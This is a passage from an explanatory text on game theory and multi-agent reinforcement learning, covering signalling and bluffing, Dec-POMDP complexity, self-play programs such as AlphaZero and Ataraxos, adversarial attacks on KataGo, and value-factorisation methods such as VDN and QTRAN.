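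The value of sending a 1 after heads depends on what player 1 would have sent after tails. The message reveals the coin flip if player 1 would have sent a 0, but reveals nothing if player 1 would have sent a 1 in both cases. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) identify this dependence on what players would have done with other information as a main reason such games are difficult. Chess has no such dependence, because the value of a move depends only on the position it leads to and the play that follows.

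### Signals and bluffs

Any action that a partner can see can carry information, even if it also has other effects. Suppose that sending a 1 reduces the pair's payoff by 0.2. If player 1 always sends 0, the pair earns 0.5 on average. If they use a code, they lose 0.2 half the time but earn 0.9 on average. A team will therefore sometimes choose an action that is worse in itself because of what the partner learns from it. The two codes are still equally good with a fair coin, but if heads were more common than tails, the pair would do better to use 1 for tails.

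In the zero-sum coin game, player 1 can hide the coin without randomising, by always sending the same bit. Player 1 can do this without losing payoff only because the bits do nothing except carry information. In most games the best action depends on what a player knows, so always taking the same action lowers that player's payoff substantially.

A small poker game shows the difficulty. Player 1 holds a high or a low card with equal probability, and player 2 holds a middle card. If player 1 checks, they compare cards and the loser pays 1. If player 1 bets, player 2 can either fold and pay 1 or call and compare cards, with the loser paying 2. Betting with the high card is never worse than checking, so player 1 only has to decide how often to bet with the low card.

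| Player 1 bets with the low card | Player 2's best response to a bet | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 0 |
| One time in three | Fold or call | 0.33 |
| Always | Call | 0 |

If player 1 never bluffs, every bet reveals the card and player 2 folds. If player 1 always bets, the card stays hidden, but player 1 loses 2 whenever it is low. If player 1 bluffs with one low card in three, a bet means a high card with probability 3/4, and player 2 has the same expected loss from folding as from calling. This randomised policy gives player 1 a profit, which neither fixed policy does. Randomising is also needed in large games, and Sokota and colleagues note that strong play in Stratego, a board game in which opponents can't see each other's pieces, requires a substantial amount of it.

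When the players' rewards are neither identical nor fully opposed, a message can convey part of what the sender knows. In a 1982 model by Crawford and Sobel, player 1 sees a number $\theta$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message. Player 2 then picks a number and wants it to equal $\theta$, while player 1 wants it to equal $\theta + d$. In every equilibrium, player 1 reveals only which of $N$ intervals contains $\theta$, and $N$ must satisfy $2dN(N-1) < 1$. Garrido-Merchán calculates that this allows at most three intervals if $d = 0.05$, two if $d = 0.1$ and one if $d = 0.25$, in which case player 2 learns nothing from the message. A larger vocabulary doesn't change these limits.

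### Turning two players into one planner

If one planner designs both players' policies, the planner can choose a code for them. The two standard ways to turn a Dec-POMDP into a problem for a single planner both have the planner choose rules instead of actions. The planner doesn't know the coin, so it tells player 1 what to send after heads and what to send after tails.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, separate the *common information*, which both players have, from what each knows privately. They then imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. Each step goes as follows:

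1. The coordinator gives each player a *prescription*, a function from that player's private information to an action.
2. Each player applies the prescription to what they privately know.
3. Whatever the players now share, such as a message, joins the common information. The coordinator updates a belief about the state and both players' private information.

The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. Nayyar and colleagues prove that its best value equals the team's best value in the original problem. Nobody has to play the coordinator, because each player has all the information the coordinator uses and can compute the same prescriptions. In the coin game, the coordinator might prescribe "1 for heads, 0 for tails". It must remember this prescription to infer heads when a 1 arrives, and it then prescribes guessing heads.

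The method saves work when the players share much of their information. Nayyar and colleagues give an example in which two players each see a shared bit and a private bit, then pick one of two actions. Each player has 16 deterministic policies, which makes 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator can consider each value of the shared bit separately. There are 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value, so the coordinator compares only 32 pairs.

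The second method also works when the players share nothing during play. Dibangoye and colleagues introduced it in 2013, and Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, set it out in full. The planner works entirely in advance and keeps track of an *occupancy state*, the probability of every combination of a state and two histories, given the rules chosen so far:

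$$\xi_t(s,h_1,h_2) = \Pr(s_t = s,\; h_1^t = h_1,\; h_2^t = h_2 \mid \text{rules before step } t).$$

In the coin game, three of player 1's rules lead to these occupancy states:

| Player 1's rule | Heads, sent 1 | Heads, sent 0 | Tails, sent 1 | Tails, sent 0 | Best chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 means heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 means tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
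| Always send 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column sums the larger of the heads and tails entries for each bit. The current occupancy state and the chosen rules fully determine the next occupancy state, because the distribution already contains all the randomness. The planner therefore faces a deterministic MDP whose states are probability distributions.

Occupancy states also work for zero-sum games. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) defines a game in which two opposed planners choose the rules. In the coin game, player 1's planner would pick "always send 1" or another uninformative rule to get the smallest number in the last column. But the planners do their calculations before play. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) points out that neither player generally has access to the occupancy state during play.

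### What separate learners lack

Both methods require the transition and observation probabilities and the rules that both players have followed so far. The coordinator method also requires specifying what the players share. A separate learner, who sees only their own observations, actions and rewards, has none of this.

As with the joint-action MDP, two players who know the model and solve the coordinator's problem separately can compute the same best value but pick different codes. The proof that a team doesn't need a real coordinator assumes that both players follow the same coordination strategy, but the reduction doesn't select one. A later section covers trained agents that end up with incompatible codes.

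In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that separate learners can reach an approximate equilibrium under hidden information, including in some games with a shared reward. They assume that each player has their own part of the state, which only that player affects and observes. They also assume that old observations quickly stop mattering, so a policy can use a short window of recent history. The first assumption rules out the coin game, where player 1's message changes what player 2 sees. It also leaves the players no way to signal, so they don't have to agree on a code.

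Even a planner who knows everything faces a very large search. Suppose two players each choose between two actions several times and get one of two private observations between choices. With three choices, a deterministic policy must specify an action for each of $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ possible observation sequences, so each player has $2^7 = 128$ policies and the pair has 16,384. With five choices the pair has about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, and with ten it has more than $10^{615}$. Peralez and colleagues have the planner choose one player's rule at a time, which takes more steps but requires far less computation at each step, without losing the optimum.

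Programs for zero-sum card games use a similar construction, with beliefs about each player's private cards given the public play. Sokota and colleagues point out that it requires more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, whereas Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of pieces.

### How hard each problem is

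Computer scientists measure difficulty by how running time grows with the length of a problem's description. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. EXP and NEXP are the corresponding classes for exponential time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest problems in it. P is smaller than EXP and NP is smaller than NEXP, and most researchers believe that EXP is smaller than NEXP.

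A fair comparison of the two reward rules has to describe both games in the same way, because a few probability tables can define a game whose full tree of possible plays is exponentially larger. The table below compares how hard it is to decide whether a given payoff is achievable, which means that player 1 can guarantee it on average in the zero-sum column and that the team can reach it together in the last column.

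| Description of the game | Zero-sum | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| One round, with a small circuit that computes each payoff | EXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Tables of probabilities, hidden information, fewer steps than states | Exponential time is enough | NEXP-complete |
| A full tree of possible plays, with hidden information | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

The first row has no hidden information, and there the zero-sum problem is harder. A team needs only one good cell in the payoff table, and running the circuit once is enough to check a proposed cell. In the zero-sum game, an equilibrium may have to mix exponentially many actions. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* proves that computing the game's exact value is EXP-complete.

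Hidden information reverses the order of difficulty. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that Dec-POMDPs with fewer steps than states are NEXP-complete, even with two players. No polynomial-time algorithm for them can exist, and if EXP is smaller than NEXP, no exponential-time algorithm can either. The problem is easier for a single player with hidden information, and an algorithm can solve it using polynomial memory.

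Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give a simpler proof in a shorter version of the paper. It starts from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete, which is to decide whether square tiles of given types can fill an $n \times n$ grid so that all neighbours are compatible and a particular tile is in the corner. The input gives $n$ in binary, so about 20 digits are enough for a grid a million squares wide. The proof turns the puzzle into a game in which each player privately sees one random position in the grid, digit by digit, and then names a tile for it. Both get −1 if they name different tiles for the same position, incompatible tiles for neighbouring positions or the wrong tile for the corner, and 0 otherwise. They can be sure of getting 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

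A single player who saw both positions would need only two tiles that fit together. Separate players don't know which square the other is looking at, so each needs a policy that covers the whole grid, and both need the same one. As with the codes, two different correct solutions may not work together.

The corresponding zero-sum game unfolds into a tree of at most exponential size, and a linear program can solve a zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its tree. Koller and Megiddo proved this in 1992 for players who remember everything they have seen and done. The small poker game shows how it works. If player 1 bluffs with probability $r$, the average payoff is $r$ when player 2 folds to every bet and $(1-r)/2$ when player 2 calls every bet. The program maximises $v$ subject to

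$$v \le r, \qquad v \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r), \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

which gives $r = v = 1/3$. For larger trees, the variables are the probabilities of player 1's possible sequences of actions, so their number grows with the tree and not with the far larger number of policies.

A team can't use this method because it chooses both factors of a product. In the coin game it has to maximise $xy$ over $x$ and $y$ together, which isn't a linear problem, and each code is a separate local maximum. Larger problems can have very many local maxima with different values. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that a simple decision problem for two teammates is NP-hard even when one has two actions and the other three.

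Goldsmith and Mundhenk's result in *Competition adds complexity* doesn't contradict this conclusion, though it may appear to, because it doesn't apply to zero-sum games between two single players. They prove that deciding whether one team has policies that earn a positive reward whatever a rival team does is complete for a class that contains NEXP and is probably larger. Their hardness proof needs at least two players on each team, so the first team also has to solve a coordination problem among its own members. They also consider only deterministic policies, which rules out bluffing at random.

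Some team problems become easier if the players can't signal. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* considers teams whose members could work out the state by combining their observations. If neither player's actions affect the other's part of the state or what the other observes, the problem is NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete. Each player can then choose actions based on the current value of their own part of the state, without remembering its history, so a policy is short enough to write down and check.

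## Training neural networks for competitive games by self-play

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so a program can't store a value for each one. Instead, it can use a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable parameters, to estimate the value of any position, including positions that never came up in training. In self-play, the network controls both players, and a learning algorithm uses the results to adjust the parameters. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, Stratego and other games. But beating people doesn't show that a program has the guarantee of an equilibrium policy, and researchers have trained otherwise weak Go programs that beat a superhuman program almost every time.

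### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its network, with parameters $\theta$, takes a position $s$ and outputs a value $V_\theta(s)$ between −1 and 1, the expected result for the player to move. It also outputs a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which gives a probability for each legal move $a$. One network can serve both players because these games are zero-sum.

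Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, describe the training loop, which repeats three steps:

1. In each position, the program runs a tree search and counts how often the search tried each move.
2. It picks a move with a probability based on these counts, and plays on until the game ends with a result $z$ of 1, 0 or −1.
3. For every position in the game, it adjusts the parameters to bring the value closer to $z$ and the policy closer to the search's move frequencies.

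The third step reduces the quantity

$$(V_\theta(s) - z)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The search starts from the current position and walks forward through possible continuations. At each position on the way, it picks the move with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found after the move so far, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count visits to the position and to the move, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages this value into $Q$ for every move along the path.

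Suppose $c = 3$ and the search has tried move A eight times, with an average value of 0.1, and move B once, with a value of 0.3. The network's policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The scores are then 0.9 for A and 1.2 for B, so the search tries B next. If B ends up with 60% of the visits, training moves the network's probability for B from 0.2 towards 0.6, and later searches start from a better guess.

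### Learning values without search

AlphaZero needs hundreds of network evaluations for every move of every training game. Boige and colleagues tested how much a program can learn without this search. Their program learns only a value, and its training target for a position is

$$\max_a \big[R(s,a) - \gamma V_\theta(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because $V_\theta(s')$ is the value to the opponent, who moves next. This is the value iteration of the earlier sections, with a network in place of the table and only the positions that occur in play instead of all of them. The program plays the move that looks best one step ahead, except for a random move 30% of the time in the smaller games.

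In Connect Four and in Hex on a 7×7 board, the program's value estimates didn't grow without limit in any of 20 training runs, although this can happen when a network learns value estimates from its own other estimates, using games that include random moves. Solvers can compute the true values of positions in both games, and the program's estimates were closer to these than the estimates of an AlphaZero program trained on the same number of positions. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that errors may partly cancel, since an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier.

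Boige and colleagues also played the simpler program against AlphaZero, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The simpler program averaged −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex. It evaluated at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero ran 512 simulations per move. In the larger games of Othello and 9×9 Go, it was weaker than an AlphaZero-style program that ran 200 simulations per move, but that program became stronger when they replaced its value estimates with the simpler program's. Search was therefore more useful in these two games for choosing a move than for learning values. They did not test chess or full-size Go.

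### Searching when players move at once

AlphaZero's search looks for a single best move, which need not exist if the players move simultaneously. Becker and Sunberg therefore treat each position in the search tree as a matrix game and solve it by *regret matching*. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing it than by playing as they did. In each round, the player chooses among actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to those regrets, so a player with regrets of 3 for heads and 1 for tails shows heads with probability 75%. In a zero-sum matrix game, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rounds.

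In their program, one network estimates values at the edge of the search, and others supply starting estimates of the regrets and average strategies. They tested it on a chase in which an attacker tries to reach a goal before a defender intercepts it. With no network on either side, the chase was nearly even, worth 0.03 to player 1. Giving a value network only to player 1 raised this to 0.62, and giving one only to player 2 lowered it to −0.59. The starting estimates for the regrets helped much less, adding about 0.05 averaged over the two roles, and only when the search gave them a small weight.

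### Training against a pool of opponents

Hidden information also calls for randomised play, which can cause self-play to cycle. In the small poker game from the previous section, player 2 should fold to a player who never bluffs. Player 1 should then bluff every time, player 2 should call every time, and player 1 should go back to never bluffing. Two networks that each learn to beat the other's latest policy can repeat this cycle throughout training, like the gradient learners in matching pennies. The cycling looks like progress because each new version beats the opponent it trained against.

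Players can escape the cycle by training against more than the latest opponent. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) divides such methods into an inner loop, which trains a policy against a pool of opponents, and an outer loop, which selects the pool. In plain self-play, the pool contains only the current policy. In *neural fictitious self-play*, the opponent is an average of all past best responses, as in fictitious play. A program can't average networks the way it averages tables, so it trains a second network to imitate the earlier policies.

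*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) keep the past policies separate. In each round, the program computes an equilibrium of the matrix game in which each player picks a policy from the pool. It then trains a new best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture and adds it to the pool. Suppose the pool for the poker game starts with "never bluff" for player 1 and "always fold" for player 2. Player 1's best response is to bluff every time, and once that policy is in the pool, player 2's best response is to call every time. The pool now gives this game, with player 1's average payoffs:

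| | Always fold | Always call |
|---|---|---|
| **Never bluff** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Always bluff** | 1 | 0 |

In its equilibrium, player 1 bluffs with one low card in three, as before, and player 2 calls two bets in three. No other policy does better against either mixture, so the method stops at an equilibrium of the whole game. In a large game, computing each best response takes a full training run, and the equilibrium may need very many of them. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a league of this kind that included agents trained specifically to find the others' weaknesses.

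### Matching the step size to the penalty

Regularisation can stop the circling without a pool. In matching pennies, suppose that each player pays a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}$ times the square of their distance from the uniform policy and takes gradient steps of size $\eta$. Each step then multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

$$(1-\eta\alpha)^2 + \eta^2,$$

which is below 1 if $\eta$ is less than about $2\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, as in the earlier example, the players spiral inwards. Because the penalty usually moves the equilibrium, the program has to weaken it as training goes on. If $\alpha$ falls to 0.01 and the steps stay the same size, the factor rises to 1.008 and the players spiral outwards. Reducing the steps to 0.01 as well brings it back below 1.

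Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, their Stratego program, around this relationship. Early in training it uses a strong penalty and large updates, which let it improve quickly, and later it reduces both. The penalty on the move-choosing network measures how far its policy is from picking a random movable piece and then a random legal move for that piece. Over about 42,000 rounds of training, the weight on this penalty falls from 0.05 to about 0.002, and the learning rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000005. The program stayed weak when they reduced the penalty too slowly. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved rapidly at first, but its play lost the randomness it needed to keep learning and often became easy to exploit.

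### How Ataraxos plays

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of the board. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and at least one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag. The Stratego program Ataraxos has one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them, and both learn from the same 163 million games of self-play. Training the move network on at most a quarter of the moves, those that turned out most surprisingly good or bad, saves time.

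After this training, a *belief network* learns to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player has seen. Self-play supplies the correct answers, since the program has access to both sides. Ataraxos then uses all this to search before each move:

1. It samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. For each legal move, it plays the game forward from these arrangements for 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both players. It averages the network's value estimates for the positions it reaches. The whole search uses about 1,000 such continuations.
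3. It makes one more regularised update to its policy, for this decision only, and draws a move from the result.

If $\hat q(a)$ is the average value for move $a$, $\pi(a)$ the move network's probability and $\rho(a)$ that of the random reference policy, the updated probability is proportional to

$$\left[e^{\hat q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{0.002}\,\pi(a)^{0.02}\right]^{1/0.022}.$$

If two moves are equally likely under both policies but one has an estimated value 0.02 higher in the search, Ataraxos will choose that move about 2.5 times as often as the other.

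Always choosing the move with the highest value would be a mistake because an opponent could exploit it, as an example from *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows. Player 2 secretly picks heads or tails, and player 1 then guesses which. A correct guess earns player 1 one point for heads and two for tails, and a wrong guess earns nothing. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two times in three. If player 1 searches on the assumption that player 2 does this, heads and tails both earn 2/3 of a point on average, so the search might select heads every time instead of the equilibrium mixture. An opponent who noticed could then pick tails every time, and player 1 would earn nothing.

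Keeping the search close to the trained policy reduces this danger. If the trained policy is nearly unexploitable and the program solves the whole game again with a fixed penalty for departing from that policy, Kubicek and colleagues prove a limit on how exploitable the result can be. A program that searches separately at each decision can exceed this limit. They also study *gadget games*, which let the opponent choose between entering the position being searched and taking a fixed payoff. With suitable payoffs, an equilibrium of the gadget game is guaranteed not to make the trained policy more exploitable.

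Sokota and colleagues measured the playing strength of Ataraxos on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. The move network alone scored 2,095. Adding search, with a penalty that kept it close to the move network, raised the score to 2,218. Without the penalty, the score with search fell to 1,733 because the search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents didn't share.

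### Results against people

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer earned \$100 for each win and \$50 for each draw, and he knew that the program would not adapt, so any weakness he found in one game would still be there in the next. At the 2025 Stratego World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. A program trained with the same method also beat three world-class players at Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player.

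Training the newer Stratego program cost less than \$8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash, cost between \$3 million and \$4.5 million to train and needed over 30 times as many games. DeepNash had lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship, including Niemeijer. The two programs have never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

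Straka and colleagues simplified the training further. Their agent, first described in June 2026, plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's general. The players move simultaneously every half second and see only the squares next to their own territory. The agent trained for a week on four graphics processors, always playing against its current version. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, apart from a small bonus for keeping its policy random. Random play almost never finds an enemy general 17 squares away, so training began with the generals two to six squares apart, and the distance gradually increased.

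By 20 September 2026, the agent had beaten Mithraaaa, whom the game's community considers its best player ever, 189 games to 67. It had also beaten shimatetsu, the other top human player, 32 to 18, a margin that would arise by chance about 3% of the time between equal players. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server.

The agent plays with a running average of its parameters that covers roughly the last 1,000 training rounds, rather than with the final parameters. Ataraxos does the same in Stratego. From the 4,000th round onwards, the averaged version was stronger than the latest version in every comparison, by a mean of 65 Elo points. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged version retains ways of dealing with opponents that the latest version no longer meets. Averaging parameters does not average the policies, so the convergence theorems for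 average iterates don't apply here.

### The same method in Hanabi and dou dizhu

Sokota and colleagues also trained versions of Ataraxos for a common-payoff game and for a game between two sides, one of which is a team. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. They give each other limited hints and try to play the cards in order, for a shared score of up to 25. Ataraxos set new records with two, three, four and five players:

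| Players | Average score without search | With search | Perfect games with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 58% |

All the players in these games were copies of the same trained agent, so the scores measure how well Ataraxos plays with copies of itself. The copies share the meanings their hints acquired in training, and the belief network learned from the same training games what each hint implies about the hidden cards. A person or an agent from another training run might mean something else by the same hint, so the scores don't show how well Ataraxos would play with either.

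The method also needed different settings for Hanabi and Stratego. In Hanabi, the regularisation is a bonus for random play that is scheduled to fall by only about a fifth, whereas the penalty on moves in Stratego falls by about 96%.

In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, one player, the landlord, plays against two others, the peasants, who win or lose together and can't see each other's cards. Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.20 points per deal when the programs took each side equally often. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search helps the peasants more than the landlord because it improves their coordination. Against the version without search, adding search gained 0.12 points for the peasants and 0.10 for the landlord, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is too small to show that search helps the peasants more.

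### Attacking a superhuman Go program

By the minimax theorem, an equilibrium policy achieves at least the value of the game against every opponent, which is a stronger standard than beating strong players. If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value is 0 by symmetry for a player who takes each colour equally often, so an equilibrium policy would at least break even on average. Nobody can compute a best response in a game this large, but training an opponent against a frozen copy of a program gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If the opponent wins 97% of games, the program's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

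*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained opponents, called *adversaries*, to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. KataGo learns in the same way as AlphaZero. An adversary starts with random parameters and learns only from its own moves. When its search looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query this network but has no access to its parameters. A random player would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn slowly, so the adversary first faces early versions without search and moves on to stronger ones as it starts to win.

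The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

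This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how much KataGo searches. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary plays poorly and loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

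### Defending KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of self-play games, 0.08%, from positions based on the cyclic attack. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to one of the retrained networks, even when that network used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. Using a slightly different form of the same attack, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

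Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was training on many more such positions, which they tested by attacking later versions of KataGo. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was replacing KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives results for several different adversaries.

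| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds, ninth-round adversary | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
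| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The adversary that discovered this attack used about 6% as much computing as KataGo's own training. The new adversary for the nine-round program used less than 5%, but more search largely protected the program from it. The ninth-round adversary, however, often won even against heavy search.

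Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced. But the program didn't learn the general idea that a large ring of stones can be captured, which amateurs pick up easily. To a person, the variants of the attack look similar and are about equally easy to stop. Finding new attacks was the slow part of the nine rounds, taking 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

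### Why the minimax theorem still holds

The theorem establishes that a policy with the guarantee exists, but these attacks show that KataGo's policy does not have it. Littman's Q-learners had the same problem in a far smaller game. Proofs that a learning method reaches equilibrium usually assume that it tries every action in every state repeatedly, or that it can compute exact best responses. But KataGo sees only a tiny fraction of Go positions and has to generalise to the rest.

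Self-play also determines which positions the network sees. If neither copy tries to build and capture large rings, the network gets little practice at judging them, and its mistakes there don't lose it games in training. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since the vision transformer had the same weakness. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, using methods such as PSRO or DeepNash's regularised learning, or letting the program keep learning while opponents look for weaknesses. Continued learning would change the problem, because all the adversaries so far have trained against a fixed policy.

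A program's record against people is a poor measure of its exploitability. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, while an adversary can play millions. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their adversaries did.

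## Training neural networks for teams with a shared reward

In a common-payoff game, both players' networks receive the same reward after each step, whichever player earned it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, a shot by the other usually leads to a worse result, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and stops improving. This "lazy agent" problem is a failure of *credit assignment*, the task of working out how much each player's action contributed to a shared reward.

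After training, each player may also have to act using only their own observations. A training method for teams has to divide credit for the shared reward between the players and still produce two policies that can run separately.

### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the program can access the full state and both players' observations and actions. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the program uses all of this information to adjust the networks, but each player's policy takes only that player's own history as input. The players can therefore act after training without the simulator or each other's observations.

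One simpler approach is *independent Q-learning*, in which each player learns separately from the shared reward. This has the problems described in the section on separate learners. Another approach is to have a single controller learn a value for every joint action. Five players with 12 actions each have 248,832 joint actions, and the controller can't run if the players can't share their observations. Using a single controller can also produce lazy agents. If one player has learned something useful, exploration by the other tends to lower the team's reward, which discourages that player from learning.

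### Adding up the players' values

*Value factorisation* builds the team's value out of separate values for each player. The simplest version, the *value-decomposition network* (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, adds them:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(h_1,h_2,a_1,a_2) = Q_1(h_1,a_1) + Q_2(h_2,a_2).$$

Here $h_i$ is player $i$'s history. Training works as in Q-learning, except that the update applies to the sum:

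1. The players act, and the team receives a reward $r$.
2. The program computes the target $r + \gamma \max Q_{\text{tot}}$ for the next step. Each player's network finds its own highest value, and the program adds the two.
3. It adjusts both networks to bring $Q_1 + Q_2$ closer to the target.

Neither network has its own reward, and training determines how the value is split between $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. After training, each player $i$ picks the action with the highest $Q_i$. Together these actions also maximise $Q_1 + Q_2$, so the players can reach the maximum sum without choosing jointly.

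Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven small two-player tasks, with ten training runs for each method. VDN did much better overall than independent learners or a single controller. In one task, the players fetch objects from the far side of a map, and the team gets 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. Each player's $Q_i$ came to predict mainly that player's own pick-ups and deliveries, although the reward did not show who had made them. The lazy agent problem persisted on a map with one narrow corridor until the two players shared network parameters.

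### A penalty for failing to coordinate

A sum can't represent every reward table. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, use this one, in which both players receive the number in the cell:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Second** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Third** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both players explore by choosing actions uniformly at random, and the program fits $Q_1 + Q_2$ to the rewards by least squares. Each player's value for an action is then, up to a constant, the average reward for that action over the partner's choices. The first action averages −5.33 and the others −4. The fitted sum is −6.22 for the best cell and −3.56 for the cells worth 0, so the players avoid the first action and earn 0 instead of 8. Ordinary separate learners make the same mistake in the climbing game because they average over the choices of a partner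 who is exploring.

The fit depends on how the partner explores. The first action has the higher average if the partner chooses it more than 3/8 of the time. In a version of the game without the third action, a partner exploring at random chooses the first action half the time, so the additive fit picks the right cell. But Garrido-Merchán calculates that its estimate for every cell is wrong by 8, and more data would not correct this.

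### Mixing values without adding them

Wrong values can mislead players about earlier decisions, even if they would choose correctly later. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a game of two steps. Player 1 first decides which of two tables the players will use. One table pays 7 whatever they do, and the other is

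$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best additive fit to the second table gives a value of 6.5 for its best cell, whose true payoff is 8. VDN would choose that cell if player 1 picked the second table, but player 1 picks the other table because its value of 7 is higher than 6.5. The team therefore receives 7 instead of 8.

Their own method, QMIX, combines the two values with a *mixing network*:

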